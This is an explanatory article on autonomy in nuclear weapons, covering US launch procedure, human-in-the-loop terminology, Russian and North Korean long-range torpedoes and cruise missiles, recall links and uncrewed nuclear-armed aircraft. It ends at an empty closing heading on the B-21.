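# Autonomous delivery of nuclear weapons: technology, law and policy

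## The steps from warning to detonation, and where autonomy could enter

Autonomous delivery of nuclear weapons means using machines instead of people to launch a nuclear weapon, steer it or choose its target. People often confuse the question of who or what decides to use the weapon with the question of what the weapon does by itself after somebody has ordered the attack. Long-range missiles have flown with nobody at the controls since the 1950s, but having a computer give the order to fire would be a much larger step.

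Nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook, estimates that they held about 12,187 warheads in January 2026. About 4,012 of those were with missiles and aircraft, and roughly 2,100 to 2,200 were kept on high alert on ballistic missiles, nearly all of them Russian or American.

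A delivery vehicle carries a warhead to its target. The main kinds are ballistic missiles, which a rocket sends onto a high arc from a silo, truck or submarine; cruise missiles, which fly through the air under power; hypersonic glide vehicles, which manoeuvre towards the target at great speed after a rocket lifts them; and aircraft carrying bombs. Missiles and torpedoes are one-way vehicles, used up in the attack, while bombers and missile submarines are reusable platforms meant to return.

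Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) connects nuclear weapons to a national leader. It comprises the people, sensors, links and procedures through which a state gets warning of nuclear use, decides on it, orders it and prevents it. *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) describes an American system with over 250 components and five jobs: watching the situation, planning, deciding, directing the forces (which includes stopping or disabling weapons) and keeping those forces ready. The system has to meet an "always/never" requirement, meaning that the forces must always be able to fire when the president orders it and must never fire without that order or by accident. Automation can help meet the "always" requirement, because a machine may keep working after an attack has killed the people or cut their links,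 but an error by that machine can violate the "never" requirement.

*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (Boulanin, 2019) counts warning and command systems, as well as warheads and missiles, as parts of a nuclear weapon system. In this sense, autonomy in nuclear weapons can mean anything from more capable radar software to an uncrewed bomber.

### Automated, autonomous, and the human "loop"

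An automated system, such as an autopilot that holds a heading, follows fixed rules that specify its response to each input. An autonomous system, such as a self-driving car in city traffic, selects its own response to what it senses, so its designers know its aims and limits but not everything it will do. There is no sharp line between the two, and an automated system with enough rules can look autonomous.

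In *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2021 paper for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, Hruby and Miller separate rules-based software, in which people write the if-then steps, from machine learning, in which the software finds patterns in data. Both can fail abruptly, rules-based software when something happens that nobody wrote a rule for, and a learned system when it meets a situation unlike its training. Often nobody can say why a learned system gave a particular answer. Hruby and Miller cite the specialists Michael Horowitz, Paul Scharre and Alexander Velez-Green, who expected nuclear systems to stay with rules because a failure would be so serious. Martin Hagström of the Swedish Defence Research Agency, writing in Boulanin's volume, adds the awkward military requirement that a system be predictable to its own operators but not to the enemy.

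International forums have no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapon systems, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), which does research for the US Congress. The US Department of Defense issued its own definition in 2012, which covers a weapon that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator", as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists that year. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update of the underlying directive within 90 days, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the think tank CSIS. The 2012 definition depends on who picks the target, so it would not cover a nuclear missile that crossed half the world by itself to a city a person had chosen. It also does not directly address a computer that decides when to fire at targets people chose years ago.

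Another set of terms describes the person's role. With a human in the loop, the system cannot act until a person authorises the specific action. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, the system acts without supervision. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* draws much the same distinctions and lists variously worded statements by seven nuclear-armed states in favour of human control.

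These terms fit single tasks better than whole systems. In February 2020 General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, then head of US Northern Command, told Congress that he favoured humans on the loop, not in it, for detecting missiles, because machines are faster. Hruby and Miller interpret American statements to mean that a person would still decide whether to launch. The claim that "there is a human in the loop" is therefore unclear unless the speaker specifies the step.

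### From the first sensor to the explosion

The United States publishes more about its launch procedure than most nuclear-armed states do, so the American chain is the easiest to follow. When an enemy attacks, the chain begins with infrared satellites, which detect the heat of a rising missile within minutes of liftoff. Ground radars track the missile later in its flight. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains this principle of "dual phenomenology," which uses two independent sources that rely on different physics, so that whatever fools one is unlikely to fool the other.

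Hruby and Miller write that human analysts at the North American Aerospace Defense Command in Colorado then check whether the satellite alert is genuine, whether radar confirms it and where the missile is heading. If they conclude it is a false alarm, they cut the notification short. In Russia, the system automatically sends its alert to the leadership, while a duty officer reports on a separate channel and can argue for blocking the alert.

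Machines already do the sensing and much of the calculation. Software could also compare a missile's heat signature with those of earlier launches from the same place, or merge the alert with other intelligence. It could send a warning before radar had confirmed anything, which would give a leader more time but less certainty. In the most autonomous case, it could declare an attack without an analyst. Training data would be scarce because newer missiles have made few test flights and warning systems have seldom failed, so engineers would have to train the software partly on simulations.

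The next step is the decision, which in the United States belongs to the president alone. The Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons* traces this rule to a 1948 National Security Council document. Military leaders join the president in an emergency conference, describe the attack and explain the options. The president can pick a prepared war plan from the "football", a case that a military aide keeps close by, or ask for an alternative if time allows. A missile from Russia takes around 30 minutes to arrive, and one from a submarine near the coast perhaps half that. The Congressional Research Service reports estimates that the president would have less than 10 minutes to absorb the information and choose, while Hruby and Miller put decision time at about 15 minutes.

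The president does not have to hurry, however. Dumbacher points out in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?* that current policy allows the country to "ride out" an attack and respond with the forces that survive. The president may also order a first strike, so the chain can start without a warning.

Any such order must also comply with international humanitarian law (IHL), or the law of armed conflict, which governs how parties to a war may fight. Among other things, IHL requires attackers to distinguish military targets from civilians and prohibits attacks whose expected civilian harm would be excessive relative to the military gain. The Congressional Research Service believes officers who doubted an order's legality would be more likely to consult the president and seek changes than to refuse it.

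A machine could assist at this step by working out the effects of each option and the enemy's likely reply. It could also, in principle, take the president's place. Kristensen and Korda report that AI is commonly assumed to serve now mainly in support roles such as maintenance, training and routine monitoring, not in launch authority. Secrecy makes this hard to check for any of the nine nuclear-armed states.

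A president who has decided on an attack must then prove their identity to officers at the Pentagon. A card nicknamed the "biscuit" reportedly holds codes unique to the president. Once the officers have checked these codes, the order goes to them and to US Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces. They can advise against it but cannot overrule it. Coded messages then go to silos, bombers and submarines by land line, undersea cable and satellite, or through flying command posts.

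The communication links need no human operator, and AI could make them more resilient by finding a working route after an attack had destroyed others, or by blocking hackers. Hruby and Miller rate such uses as fairly low-risk. A machine could also check the codes and forward the order without an officer. That would save seconds but remove the last conversation in which someone might tell the president that the situation had changed.

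In the missile fields, two officers underground receive the message. According to the National Park Service, the crew at Delta One, a Cold War launch control centre, would have heard an alarm and a coded message, verified the message, and unlocked a small red safe that held two keys. Wiese's *The myth of the big red button*, an Air Force article, outlines the sequence for today's Minuteman III, the American land-based long-range missile. A code first enables the missile. Both officers then turn their keys and switches at the same moment, which sends one "launch vote". A launch requires votes from two separate crews. Several crews can override one that tries to block an authorised launch, and if all the crews were compromised, an aircraft could fire the missiles by radio.

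A simple computer that checks the code and launches the missile could replace the missile launch crews. Such a computer would be automated, not autonomous, and the president would still have made the decision. But it would remove the current requirement that at least four people act together before a missile leaves its silo.

After launch, whether people can still stop an attack depends on the vehicle. A bomber crew can turn back until it releases its weapon. Nobody can recall a ballistic missile, and it has no contact with anyone in flight, but Hruby and Miller do not count it as fully autonomous because it follows a predetermined course to a target that people programmed before launch. Test missiles carry explosives so that controllers can destroy them in flight, but the Albuquerque Journal's *ICBM test a work of human as well as technical coordination* describes technicians adding these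 at the test range, after the Air Force has removed the missile's nuclear material.

A fully autonomous vehicle could change its route, avoid obstacles or interceptors, identify a target, loiter or return home without human engagement. In 2021 Hruby and Miller knew of no nuclear weapon that met this description. They listed reliable object recognition and navigation without satellite signals among the unsolved problems.

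Detonation, the last step, is automatic. A fuze sets off the warhead when it senses a condition that people chose in advance, such as a certain height above the ground. Fuzes already worked this way in 1945. People control detonation earlier, by choosing the settings and by using coded locks called permissive action links. Dumbacher writes that these locks have guarded US weapons against unauthorised use since the 1960s. A more capable weapon might disable itself if something had gone wrong, but it would need a reliable way to detect that.

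### Autonomy in launch and autonomy in delivery

Autonomy in launch means that a machine, not a person, decides to use a nuclear weapon. Two American military educators, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, have argued for something like this. They say faster weapons leave leaders too little time, and they want an AI system with predetermined responses that "detects, decides, and directs strategic forces" (quoted in Hruby and Miller). Such a system could run entirely on fixed rules, which would make it automated in the strict sense, but it would still count as autonomy in launch because no person would decide at the time. The Soviet Union built a partial precedent, Perimeter, which by most accounts left the final step to officers.

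Autonomy in delivery begins after a person has ordered the attack, when the vehicle navigates, and in some cases also selects its target, without further human input. For example, a president could order a nuclear cruise missile launched against an aircraft carrier group whose position is uncertain, and the missile would search the sea and pick out the ships with its own sensors. Hruby and Miller expect that interest in hunting moving targets this way could grow. Navigating without selecting a target is a weaker form of autonomy, and may be all that Poseidon, a nuclear-powered Russian torpedo, needs.

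Launch can be autonomous without delivery being autonomous, and the reverse is also possible. A computer could launch a ballistic missile of 1970s design at a preset target, and a president could personally order a strike by a missile that searches for ships on its own. A fault in launch can start a nuclear war that nobody chose, while a fault in delivery sends the warhead of a deliberate attack to the wrong place.

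Conditional orders are harder to classify. The retired admiral James Winnefeld has proposed that a president decide, while enemy missiles are still thought to be in flight, what the forces should do if nuclear explosions follow and the president dies. The forces would act only after they had confirmed several explosions and a number of hours had passed. Dumbacher thinks the military is unlikely to adopt such a scheme. In Winnefeld's version, a person clearly makes the decision. If sensors and software confirmed the explosions and sent the order, the president would still have chosen the response, but a machine would have determined that the conditions for it had been met.

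## One-way vehicles: missiles and nuclear torpedoes

Autonomy in delivery is as old as the long-range missile. Boulanin regards ballistic missiles in flight as already operating "de facto autonomously", even though people fix their targets in advance. Russia and North Korea have tested vehicles that would travel for hours or days to reach their targets, including a nuclear-powered torpedo. Makers might want a weapon to handle more by itself the longer it travels alone.

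### How a missile finds its way

A ballistic missile navigates by inertial guidance, a form of dead reckoning. Before launch, its computer holds the coordinates of the launch point and the target. In flight, accelerometers measure the missile's acceleration and gyroscopes measure its rotation. The computer adds up the accelerations to get velocity and the velocities to get position, and adjusts the engines to keep the missile on its planned path. An enemy cannot jam this method because it needs no outside signal. Small measurement errors accumulate, and some missiles correct for them by sighting on the stars. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) lists both methods among the kinds of automation that nuclear forces have long accepted.

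An intercontinental missile does most of its steering during its powered phase, which lasts about five minutes according to *Disabling a Nuclear Weapon in Midflight* (Allen and Levin, 2024). It then coasts for another 20 to 25 minutes on an arc that depends only on its speed, its direction and gravity. One missile may carry several warheads with separate targets, but people set all of those targets before launch.

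A missile's target can be set seconds before launch. After the Cold War, the United States reportedly aimed its missiles at the open ocean in peacetime, and Russia removed the wartime targets from its own. According to Horowitz and colleagues, each side could reportedly restore the targets of its whole force in about 10 seconds. Russian missiles would also reportedly revert to their wartime targets in the United States if someone launched them without a flight plan. If that is right, a Russian missile launched by accident would have flown to a real target that nobody had chosen that day.

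Cruise missiles are harder to navigate because they fly low for hours, which gives inertial errors time to grow. Frankel (1990), in *Aborting Unauthorized Launches of Nuclear-armed Ballistic Missiles through Postlaunch Destruction*, describes onboard processors that steer by inertial guidance or by radar that follows the terrain. A missile can also find its position by comparing the height of the ground beneath it with a stored map. It navigates itself in the sense that it keeps correcting its course back to a path that planners drew.

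Machine learning could reduce that dependence on planners. Boulanin expects it to help delivery vehicles navigate more precisely with fewer settings entered by people, and to make them harder to jam or mislead with false signals. Several countries are studying control systems based on machine learning for hypersonic vehicles, which fly too fast for a person to steer. These uses concern flight and navigation, and a person could still choose the target.

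### Why armed missiles have no recall link

Test missiles have had a remote destruct capability for decades, but the United States left it out of armed missiles. Strategic Air Command, which ran the American bombers and land-based missiles during the Cold War, refused to add it for fear that the Soviet Union would find a way to blow up the whole force in mid-flight. Allen and Levin take this account from Eric Schlosser's book *Command and Control*. They also cite General Thomas Power, an early head of the command, who objected that any recall or self-destruct device would let people with inside knowledge turn the weapons into duds.

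A recall link would make the "never" half of the "always/never" requirement easier to meet and the "always" half harder. Frankel, a physicist at the University of Pennsylvania, thought engineers could make the harm to "always" very small. The destruct code would be a random number, so an enemy who intercepted one code would learn nothing about the next. The missile would accept only a few attempts at a code with billions of possible combinations. Officials could split the codes and store the parts in different places. Once a government had irrevocably decided to attack, it could send a second command to switch the destruct device off permanently.

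Allen, a retired Marine Corps general, and Levin, who runs a technology company, made much the same case in 2024. They argue that encryption and satellite links have improved enough to make a secure one-way channel to a missile practical, and they want one in Sentinel, the planned replacement for the Minuteman III.

The argument about code-breaking seems sound to me as far as it goes, but spies and disloyal insiders are a different problem.

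Frankel concedes that no design can eliminate the risk of espionage. He quotes McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser, who remarked that a president would want to hear that there was no risk at all. Retired submarine commanders told Frankel that they disliked the idea because it would add another device that could break.

A country that used a recall link would also have to convince the other side that the missile was no longer a threat. The cheapest method would be to disarm the warhead quietly, but the warhead would still appear on the target country's radar, and that country might retaliate before it landed. Frankel therefore wanted the missile to be destroyed in a way the other side could observe, with an immediate warning giving its position and course.

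The effect on leaders is harder to predict. A president who could call off missiles after launch would gain roughly 20 minutes to find out whether a warning was a false alarm, but might also be more willing to launch on that warning. Frankel acknowledged that leaders might "play chicken" this way but thought Cold War history made it unlikely.

In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed that, after an accidental or unauthorised launch, the owner of the weapon would make every effort to render it harmless or destroy it. Frankel searched archives and questioned former officials but found no American study of how to do so. Allen and Levin write that in 2024 armed missiles still had no link for disabling or destroying them after launch. The lack of a link also matters legally, because international humanitarian law (IHL) requires an attacker to cancel an attack that proves unlawful.

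### Poseidon

Poseidon is a Russian torpedo with a small nuclear reactor for propulsion and a nuclear warhead. It is about 20 metres long and up to 2 metres across, according to 凤凰网's *俄军“波塞冬”核动力无人潜航器试验推进 “哈巴罗夫斯克”号核潜艇已出海测试* (2026), a Chinese report that relays comments by Russian experts from the newspaper *Izvestia*. The idea goes back to the 1950s. Soviet designers gave it up then because they could not fit a reactor into the hull, which limited the range to 30 kilometres, according to the Slovenian newspaper Slovenske novice's *V Belem morju izplula »podmornica sodnega dne«, nosi lahko več jedrskih konic*. Russia returned to the plan in the early 2000s. A Russian television report revealed the weapon in 2015, and President Vladimir Putin confirmed it in March 2018, saying it was meant for use against aircraft carrier groups and coastal targets.

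Putin has called Poseidon's power far greater than that of Sarmat, Russia's newest heavy intercontinental missile, according to *Russia gradually develops nuclear forces* by the state news agency TASS. Outside estimates of the warhead's yield start at about 2 megatons, while some early reports gave tens of megatons. Boulanin gives a reported range of 10,000 kilometres, a depth of 1,000 metres and a speed of 56 knots (about 104 km/h). Experts cited in 凤凰网's report believe it can reach 110 to 130 km/h. VietNamNet's *Nga sắp kích hoạt ‘vũ khí ngày tận thế’ Poseidon* (2026) gives a higher figure of 185 km/h, but adds that many Western experts consider 60 to 70 knots (about 110 to 130 km/h) more realistic.

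Russia tested Poseidon on 28 October 2025, and Putin announced the next day that the test had succeeded. On 12 May 2026 he said work on it was "in the final stage", and on 26 July he told naval commanders that it was in final preparation for combat duty.

The state of the submarines suggests a later date. Russia held the launching ceremony for the *Khabarovsk*, the first boat intended as a standard carrier, in November 2025. It first went to sea on 16 or 17 August 2026 and can carry up to six torpedoes, according to Gazzetta.gr's *Το «υποβρύχιο της Αποκάλυψης» βγήκε στη θάλασσα*, a Greek summary of *Telegraph* reporting. The *Izvestia* experts expect the navy to receive the boat within a year or two and to begin patrols with Poseidon before 2030. One of them, Dmitry Kornev, thinks an older research submarine, the *Belgorod*, will first have to complete a full programme of trials. Honrada,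 in *Новая российская подводная лодка с ядерными торпедами будет искать бреши*, cites the naval writer Norman Polmar's estimate that Russia plans 30 torpedoes on four submarines. In late 2026, Russia had tested the weapon but had not begun regular patrols with it.

### Burevestnik

Burevestnik is a cruise missile that also runs on nuclear power. Russian officials say it has unlimited range, flies low, is hard to detect and follows an unpredictable path around defences. On 26 October 2025 General Valery Gerasimov, chief of the Russian General Staff, told Putin that a test had succeeded and that the missile had flown 14,000 kilometres in about 15 hours. That is an average of about 930 km/h, roughly the speed of an airliner. The Defence Ministry published no video of the flight, but Norwegian military intelligence later confirmed it, according to *Росія готує нові випробування ядерного "Буревісника"*,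 a report in the Ukrainian magazine Фокус.

Censor.NET's *Russia is likely preparing new test of 'Burevestnik' cruise missile* reports that American intelligence and Western analysts counted at least 13 tests of the Burevestnik by 2019 and considered only two even partly successful. In August 2019 an explosion linked to the programme killed five employees of Rosatom, the state nuclear company, near the northern village of Nyonoksa. Two more people died later, presumably of radiation sickness. Russia then moved the tests to the Arctic archipelago of Novaya Zemlya. Analysts believe that air flows directly through the missile's reactor to cool it, in which case the missile would leave a radioactive trail.

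Russian statements about Burevestnik's readiness are not entirely consistent. Censor.NET reports that Putin declared the trials complete after the October 2025 flight, yet in May 2026 he described the missile, like Poseidon, as nearly finished. In late August 2026, both of Russia's aircraft for tracking missile tests were at an airfield on Novaya Zemlya. An analyst quoted in The Insider's *Russia is preparing another test of its “flying Chornobyl” Burevestnik cruise missile* (2026) saw this as a possible sign of another test. It is unclear whether a flight followed.

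### Haeil

North Korea's Haeil, whose name means "tsunami", is an underwater drone that the government says can carry a nuclear warhead into enemy waters and raise destructive waves against ports and warships. It appeared in a Pyongyang parade on 27 July 2023. In an October 2026 newspaper column, *North Korea's underwater threat demands vigilance*, Jeong dates the drone's tests to 2023 and 2024. The most detailed claim is that a version called Haeil-2 travelled 1,000 kilometres underwater in 71 hours and 6 minutes, an average of about 14 km/h.

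These figures come from North Korea alone, and it is unclear whether the drone is in service. Jeong notes that some observers dismiss the country's underwater weapons as exaggeration, but warns that treating repeated demonstrations as bluff would be complacent. In October 2026 North Korea tested a different underwater weapon, a fast guided torpedo called Zam-2.0, and nobody outside the country has verified its performance either.

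### Time between release and impact

An intercontinental missile arrives before a government could negotiate anything. A torpedo crossing an ocean might still be at sea several days later.

| Vehicle | Journey | Time | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submarine-launched ballistic missile | American submarine to Russia | about 15 minutes | Allen and Levin |
| Intercontinental ballistic missile | United States to Russia | about 30 minutes | Allen and Levin |
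| Burevestnik | 14,000 km | about 15 hours | Russian claim, TASS |
| Haeil-2 | 1,000 km | about 71 hours | North Korean claim, Jeong |
| Poseidon | 8,000 km at 100 km/h | 80 hours | Calculation from an assumed speed |

A shorter route or a higher speed considerably reduces Poseidon's travel time. Assuming a speed of 70 knots, Horowitz and colleagues estimated that Poseidon would take about 57 hours to reach New York from the Barents Sea, 41 hours from the Denmark Strait between Greenland and Iceland, and a little over 10 hours from near Bermuda. But a submarine launching it from near Bermuda would have to operate much closer to American coastal defences.

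Long transit times make it harder to end a war. Suppose Russia released a Poseidon on Monday and both governments agreed to a ceasefire on Wednesday. If nobody could recall the torpedo, it would still destroy a harbour on Thursday. Russia could warn the other side, which might then evacuate the port or hunt for the weapon, but Russia would have to reveal the route and hope the other side believed the warning. Horowitz and colleagues argue more generally that Russian leaders would have little room to negotiate once a nuclear strike was on its way.

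A recall link would therefore be more useful on a slow torpedo than on a ballistic missile, but it would also be harder to build because radio waves travel poorly through seawater. Boulanin gives this as the main reason for Poseidon's autonomy, since nobody can steer a deep underwater vehicle by remote control. Horowitz and colleagues add that even a working link could fail at the wrong moment or give hackers access. A cruise missile is easier to reach by radio, and Frankel suggested that one could turn towards empty ocean on command.

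### Choosing targets and waiting for orders

Horowitz and colleagues wrote in 2019 that there was no evidence that Poseidon could select its own target. The Russian statements of 2025 and 2026 described here concern its power and readiness, so they are no reason to revise that judgement. One Russian outlet suggested in 2016 that the torpedo might use AI to evade anti-submarine forces. The naval analyst H. I. Sutton disputed this. He expected simple operating modes and fairly direct routes, because simple systems are more reliable. Even if the outlet was right, a torpedo that evades ships on its way to a port chosen by people is not selecting its own target.

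VietNamNet says Poseidon combines AI with satellite navigation, but offers no evidence for the AI. Satellite navigation could help only near the surface, because the signals do not reach a vehicle hundreds of metres down. Russia's official claims about Burevestnik concern range and evasive flight, and North Korea's claims about Haeil concern endurance and the size of the explosion. A preset route and target would be enough for everything that either government says it has demonstrated.

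Onboard target selection would add almost nothing against a city or a naval base, because neither moves. But a carrier group sailing at 40 km/h could be 3,200 kilometres away by the time a torpedo had completed an 80-hour journey. To hit it, the torpedo would need either updated information on the way or sensors and software to search for and recognise the ships. Putin has named carrier groups as targets, so Russia has a plausible motive to add such a capability, at least for long-range attacks. A torpedo launched from a few hours away might need only the group's last known position and a very large warhead.

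Letting a weapon pick its own target would create a new risk. Horowitz and colleagues warn that a weapon that picked the wrong target could widen a war its owner meant to limit, or strike a country that had no part in the war.

It is less clear whether Poseidon can wait at sea for orders. Dmitry Boltenkov, another of the *Izvestia* experts quoted by 凤凰网, says that it can lie still in the ocean and set off as soon as it receives a signal. William Alberque, a former NATO and American arms control official, told the *Telegraph* that such a vehicle could in theory remain at sea for long periods as a weapon of retaliation. Horowitz and colleagues also mention reports that Russia had developed a seabed launcher. No one has publicly demonstrated a Poseidon waiting at sea.

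Horowitz and colleagues point out that a vehicle able to loiter before it receives authority to strike may leave its launcher when no attack is imminent. A torpedo released from a submarine to wait in this way would resemble an uncrewed vessel on patrol more than an ordinary torpedo, and an adversary that detected it would have to guess which it was. The ability to wait is also in some tension with the case against recall. A torpedo that can receive a start signal on the seabed must have a working receiver, so it could in principle accept a cancellation too, at least until it moved off. An enemy could try to jam that channel or send false signals over it.

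It would also matter who or what launches the torpedo. Honrada relays a speculative suggestion that Poseidon could become a semi-autonomous part of Perimeter, the Soviet-built retaliation system, and be launched when sensors detected nuclear explosions and contact with Moscow had failed. This use would raise a question of launch rather than delivery, because the launch would depend on an automated system instead of a fresh order from the leadership.

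### The military case, and the doubts

Russia justifies both nuclear-powered weapons by pointing to American missile defence. According to TASS, work on Burevestnik began after the United States decided in 2001 to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which had limited such defences since 1972. Horowitz and colleagues explain that Russian leaders fear that precise non-nuclear weapons could destroy many Russian missiles before launch, and that interceptors could then stop the rest. A torpedo or a low-flying cruise missile would avoid interceptors built to hit warheads high above the Earth.

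The worry about surviving a first strike is older than those defences. Petr Topychkanov, writing in Boulanin's volume, traces it to Soviet doubts about how much of the arsenal would survive an American attack. He argues that today's much smaller Russian arsenal makes the problem worse, because what survived would not be enough for mass retaliation. North Korea's reasoning is more local. Jeong writes that its navy cannot match the South Korean and American fleets in open battle and has relied since the Korean War on mines, small submarines and surprise.

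However, Poseidon only partly addresses the Russian fear, because it can reach ports and coastal cities but not the command centres, missile fields and leadership bunkers that lie inland. Horowitz and colleagues therefore think that even a torpedo certain to get through would add only marginally to Russia's ability to retaliate, though it would matter more against a country whose important targets lay mostly on the coast. The huge warhead also makes it a poor choice for a limited strike meant to frighten an opponent into stopping, since devastation on that scale invites retaliation in kind. They see more military value in attacks on ships, where a nuclear explosion might kill fewer civilians, which might make leaders more tempted to use one.

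Experts also disagree about how well Poseidon would survive the journey to its target. Boltenkov says that only certain torpedoes could catch it, and only with great luck. But Poseidon would make more noise at high speed, and Slovenske novice reports experts' concern that NATO sonar could then detect it quickly. Slowing down would make it quieter but lengthen a journey that already takes days. Richard Connolly, a specialist on the Russian military at the Royal United Services Institute in London, doubts that NATO should spend billions on defences against Poseidon, because he expects Russia to use it only once a general nuclear war is under way.

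Unlike Poseidon, Burevestnik could reach inland targets from unexpected directions. But it takes many hours to arrive, has a bad safety record and may scatter radioactive material over every country it crosses, including Russia. According to Фокус, CSIS analyst Patrycja Bazylczyk thinks its main purpose is to put psychological pressure on the United States and its allies. Alberque sees a similar role for Poseidon, alongside retaliation. A weapon built for pressure only has to seem likely to work, so its owner has a reason to announce successes early and leave questions about its autonomy unanswered.

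## Uncrewed aircraft and vessels on patrol with nuclear weapons

A missile normally leaves its launcher because somebody has ordered an attack. A bomber or submarine can carry nuclear weapons for days or months without anyone intending to use them, and it is supposed to bring them home. It can therefore crash, lose contact with its base or be captured in peacetime with live warheads aboard. At present, a crew is there to handle such problems. Horowitz and colleagues see the ability to go on patrol as the fundamental difference between a recoverable uncrewed platform and a missile. There is no public evidence that any state has yet sent a nuclear-armed aircraft or submarine on patrol without a crew.

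### Why a government might want one

The main attraction of uncrewed patrols is endurance. A surprise attack can easily destroy a bomber parked at its base but not one in the air, and fatigue limits how long a crew can keep it there. According to Horowitz and colleagues, crews of the American B-2 bomber have flown missions of up to 40 hours, while uncrewed aircraft have flown for 80. Keeping one aircraft always in the air would take about 220 flights a year at 40 hours each, or about 110 at 80 hours. With refuelling, an uncrewed bomber might stay up for several days, until it ran short of engine lubricant or something broke. The paper also cites a 64-day record for a refuelled aircraft, but two men set it in a small Cessna in 1958, so it is weak evidence that removing the crew would extend flights.

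In a crisis, leaders could keep nuclear-armed uncrewed aircraft near an adversary as a warning and recall them if tension eased, as long as the radio link still worked. The ability to recall them is an advantage over ballistic missiles but not over crewed bombers, which can also turn back.

A state could send an uncrewed aircraft into heavily defended airspace without risking a crew. It could disperse small ones among many short airstrips so that no single attack would destroy them all. Horowitz and colleagues suggest that a weaker nuclear state might see drones as a cheaper, longer-ranged substitute for bombers, though cheap drones would probably be less likely to survive an enemy's defences. A ruler afraid of a coup might also like automation because fewer officers would control the weapons.

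### What a crew contributes

A bomber crew checks that a coded order to attack is genuine before acting on it. A computer could do this too, and might make fewer mistakes. But it would not detect that a correctly coded order made no sense in the circumstances, and it could not refuse to carry it out. In the air, the crew also meets the American requirement that at least two authorised people be present wherever someone has access to a nuclear weapon, so that nobody can tamper with it alone.

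Horowitz and colleagues argue that leaders who sent out an uncrewed nuclear platform would in effect delegate the decision to start a nuclear war to its communication links and onboard automation. This seems too strong for an aircraft that cannot release a weapon without a coded order from the president. In that design, the president still makes the decision and delegates only custody of the weapon to the machine. The argument is much stronger if a fault or an intruder could produce a false order that the aircraft would accept.

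Designers would also have to choose what the aircraft does when it loses contact. If it flies home, an enemy could cancel an attack by jamming the link. If it carries on, a government that had changed its mind could not stop it. If software allowed the aircraft to attack after losing contact, without ever having received an order to do so, that would be autonomy in launch. Crewed bombers also have fixed rules for lost contact, but a crew can try another radio or work out whether the silence was caused by a broken antenna or a war.

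Hackers might also break into an uncrewed aircraft through its communication link or the software that ground staff use for maintenance. On a crewed aircraft, somebody could physically switch off the affected system. Cutting an uncrewed aircraft's links would close one route to hackers but would also make recall impossible. In the worst case that Horowitz and colleagues describe, a third party takes over one state's nuclear platform and uses it to attack another state, which then blames the owner.

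Ordinary software faults can be nearly as disruptive. In 2007 eight American F-22 fighters lost their navigation, fuel systems and some communications when they crossed the International Date Line. The pilots got back to Hawaii by following their refuelling tankers. Software could have done the same only if its designers had anticipated this situation.

Hruby and Miller concluded in 2021 that fully autonomous nuclear weapon systems should be banned until the technology was better understood and proven. Such a ban would not cover a remotely piloted bomber, although it would raise most of the same custody problems.

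### Crashes

The United States kept B-52 bombers with hydrogen bombs in the air around the clock for much of the 1960s. On 17 January 1966, one of the bombers collided with its refuelling tanker over Palomares, on the south-eastern coast of Spain. Seven of the eleven men on the two aircraft died, and four bombs fell. Two hit the ground and their conventional explosives went off, scattering plutonium over farmland. A third landed largely intact, and the fourth sank in the Mediterranean. The US Navy took about 80 days to find and raise it, with help from a fisherman who had seen it come down. American troops dug up contaminated soil and shipped it to the United States.

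Two years later, on 21 January 1968, a fire broke out in the cabin of a B-52 near Thule Air Base in Greenland. The crew fought it with extinguishers, asked for an emergency landing and turned towards the base. Smoke and a loss of electrical power forced them to bail out, and one of the seven died. The bomber crashed onto the sea ice with four hydrogen bombs aboard, and again the bombs' conventional explosives detonated and spread plutonium. American and Danish workers spent months removing wreckage and contaminated snow. The United States ended its airborne alert almost at once.

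Neither the Palomares crew nor the Thule crew secured its weapons after the crash. The Palomares crew had no chance to, and the Thule crew helped only beforehand, by fighting the fire and heading for an American base. Large teams carried out the recovery with the consent of friendly governments. An uncrewed bomber that broke up in the air would need the same teams, so the lack of a crew might make little difference on the ground. However, using uncrewed bombers for their greater endurance would revive the practice of keeping nuclear-armed bombers in the air, which the United States gave up after these two accidents.

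The absence of a crew matters more when an aircraft lands intact in the wrong country. In 2011 an American RQ-170 stealth drone crashed in Iran, and the Iranian government obtained its technology. White (2026), in *US destroyed a lost Reaper drone after hard landing in Middle East*, describes a $23 million MQ-9 drone whose engine failed in August 2025 because of a damaged wire in the fuel system. Its crew in South Dakota tried twice to restart the engine, then glided the aircraft for nearly 10 minutes to a forced landing in an undisclosed country. American forces recovered the sensitive equipment and destroyed the rest on site.

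A nuclear weapon would have made that recovery much harder. White notes that American forces commonly bomb disabled aircraft to keep them out of enemy hands. Bombing an aircraft with a warhead inside could scatter plutonium, as the impact did at Palomares, so troops would first have to reach the wreck and remove the weapon. In hostile territory they might have to fight their way in, even though the aircraft had crashed in peacetime.

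### Uncrewed submarines

A crewed missile submarine can hide for months, and an enemy would struggle to destroy it in a first strike, so it already serves much of the purpose of an uncrewed bomber. Removing the crew would allow a smaller boat and longer patrols, since food and fatigue limit how long people can stay at sea. But most uncrewed underwater vehicles run on batteries or fuel cells and soon have to return to base. A reactor would remove that limit, as it does for the Poseidon torpedo, but nobody would be aboard to repair it.

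An uncrewed submarine would be harder to supervise than an uncrewed aircraft. A pilot can watch and steer a drone through a satellite link, but Horowitz and colleagues point out that underwater communication works only over fairly short distances and carries little data. Very-low-frequency radio can deliver a brief coded order to a submerged boat, but it cannot show commanders what the boat is doing, and a boat that came up to report would risk revealing its position. A "human on the loop" could therefore intervene only occasionally. A rival navy might also feel freer to seize a vessel with nobody aboard, and lawyers disagree about whether such a vessel counts as a warship.

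### The B-21 and its optional crew

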